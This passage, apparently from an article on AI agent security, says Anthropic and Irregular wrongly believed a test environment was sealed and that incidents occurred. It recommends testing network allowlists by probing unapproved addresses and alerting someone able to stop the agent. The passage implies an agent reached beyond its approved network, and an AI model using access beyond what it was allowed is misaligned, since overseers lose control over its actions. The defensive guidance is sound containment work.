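An allowlist also has to work as its owner believes it does. Anthropic and Irregular both thought their test environment was sealed until the review in July showed otherwise. Anthropic says that carefully checking every internet route before a test is one measure that could have prevented the incidents. A company can run such a check by trying to reach an unapproved address from inside the restricted environment, and repeat it after each network change. The attempt should fail and alert someone with the authority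 to stop the agent.
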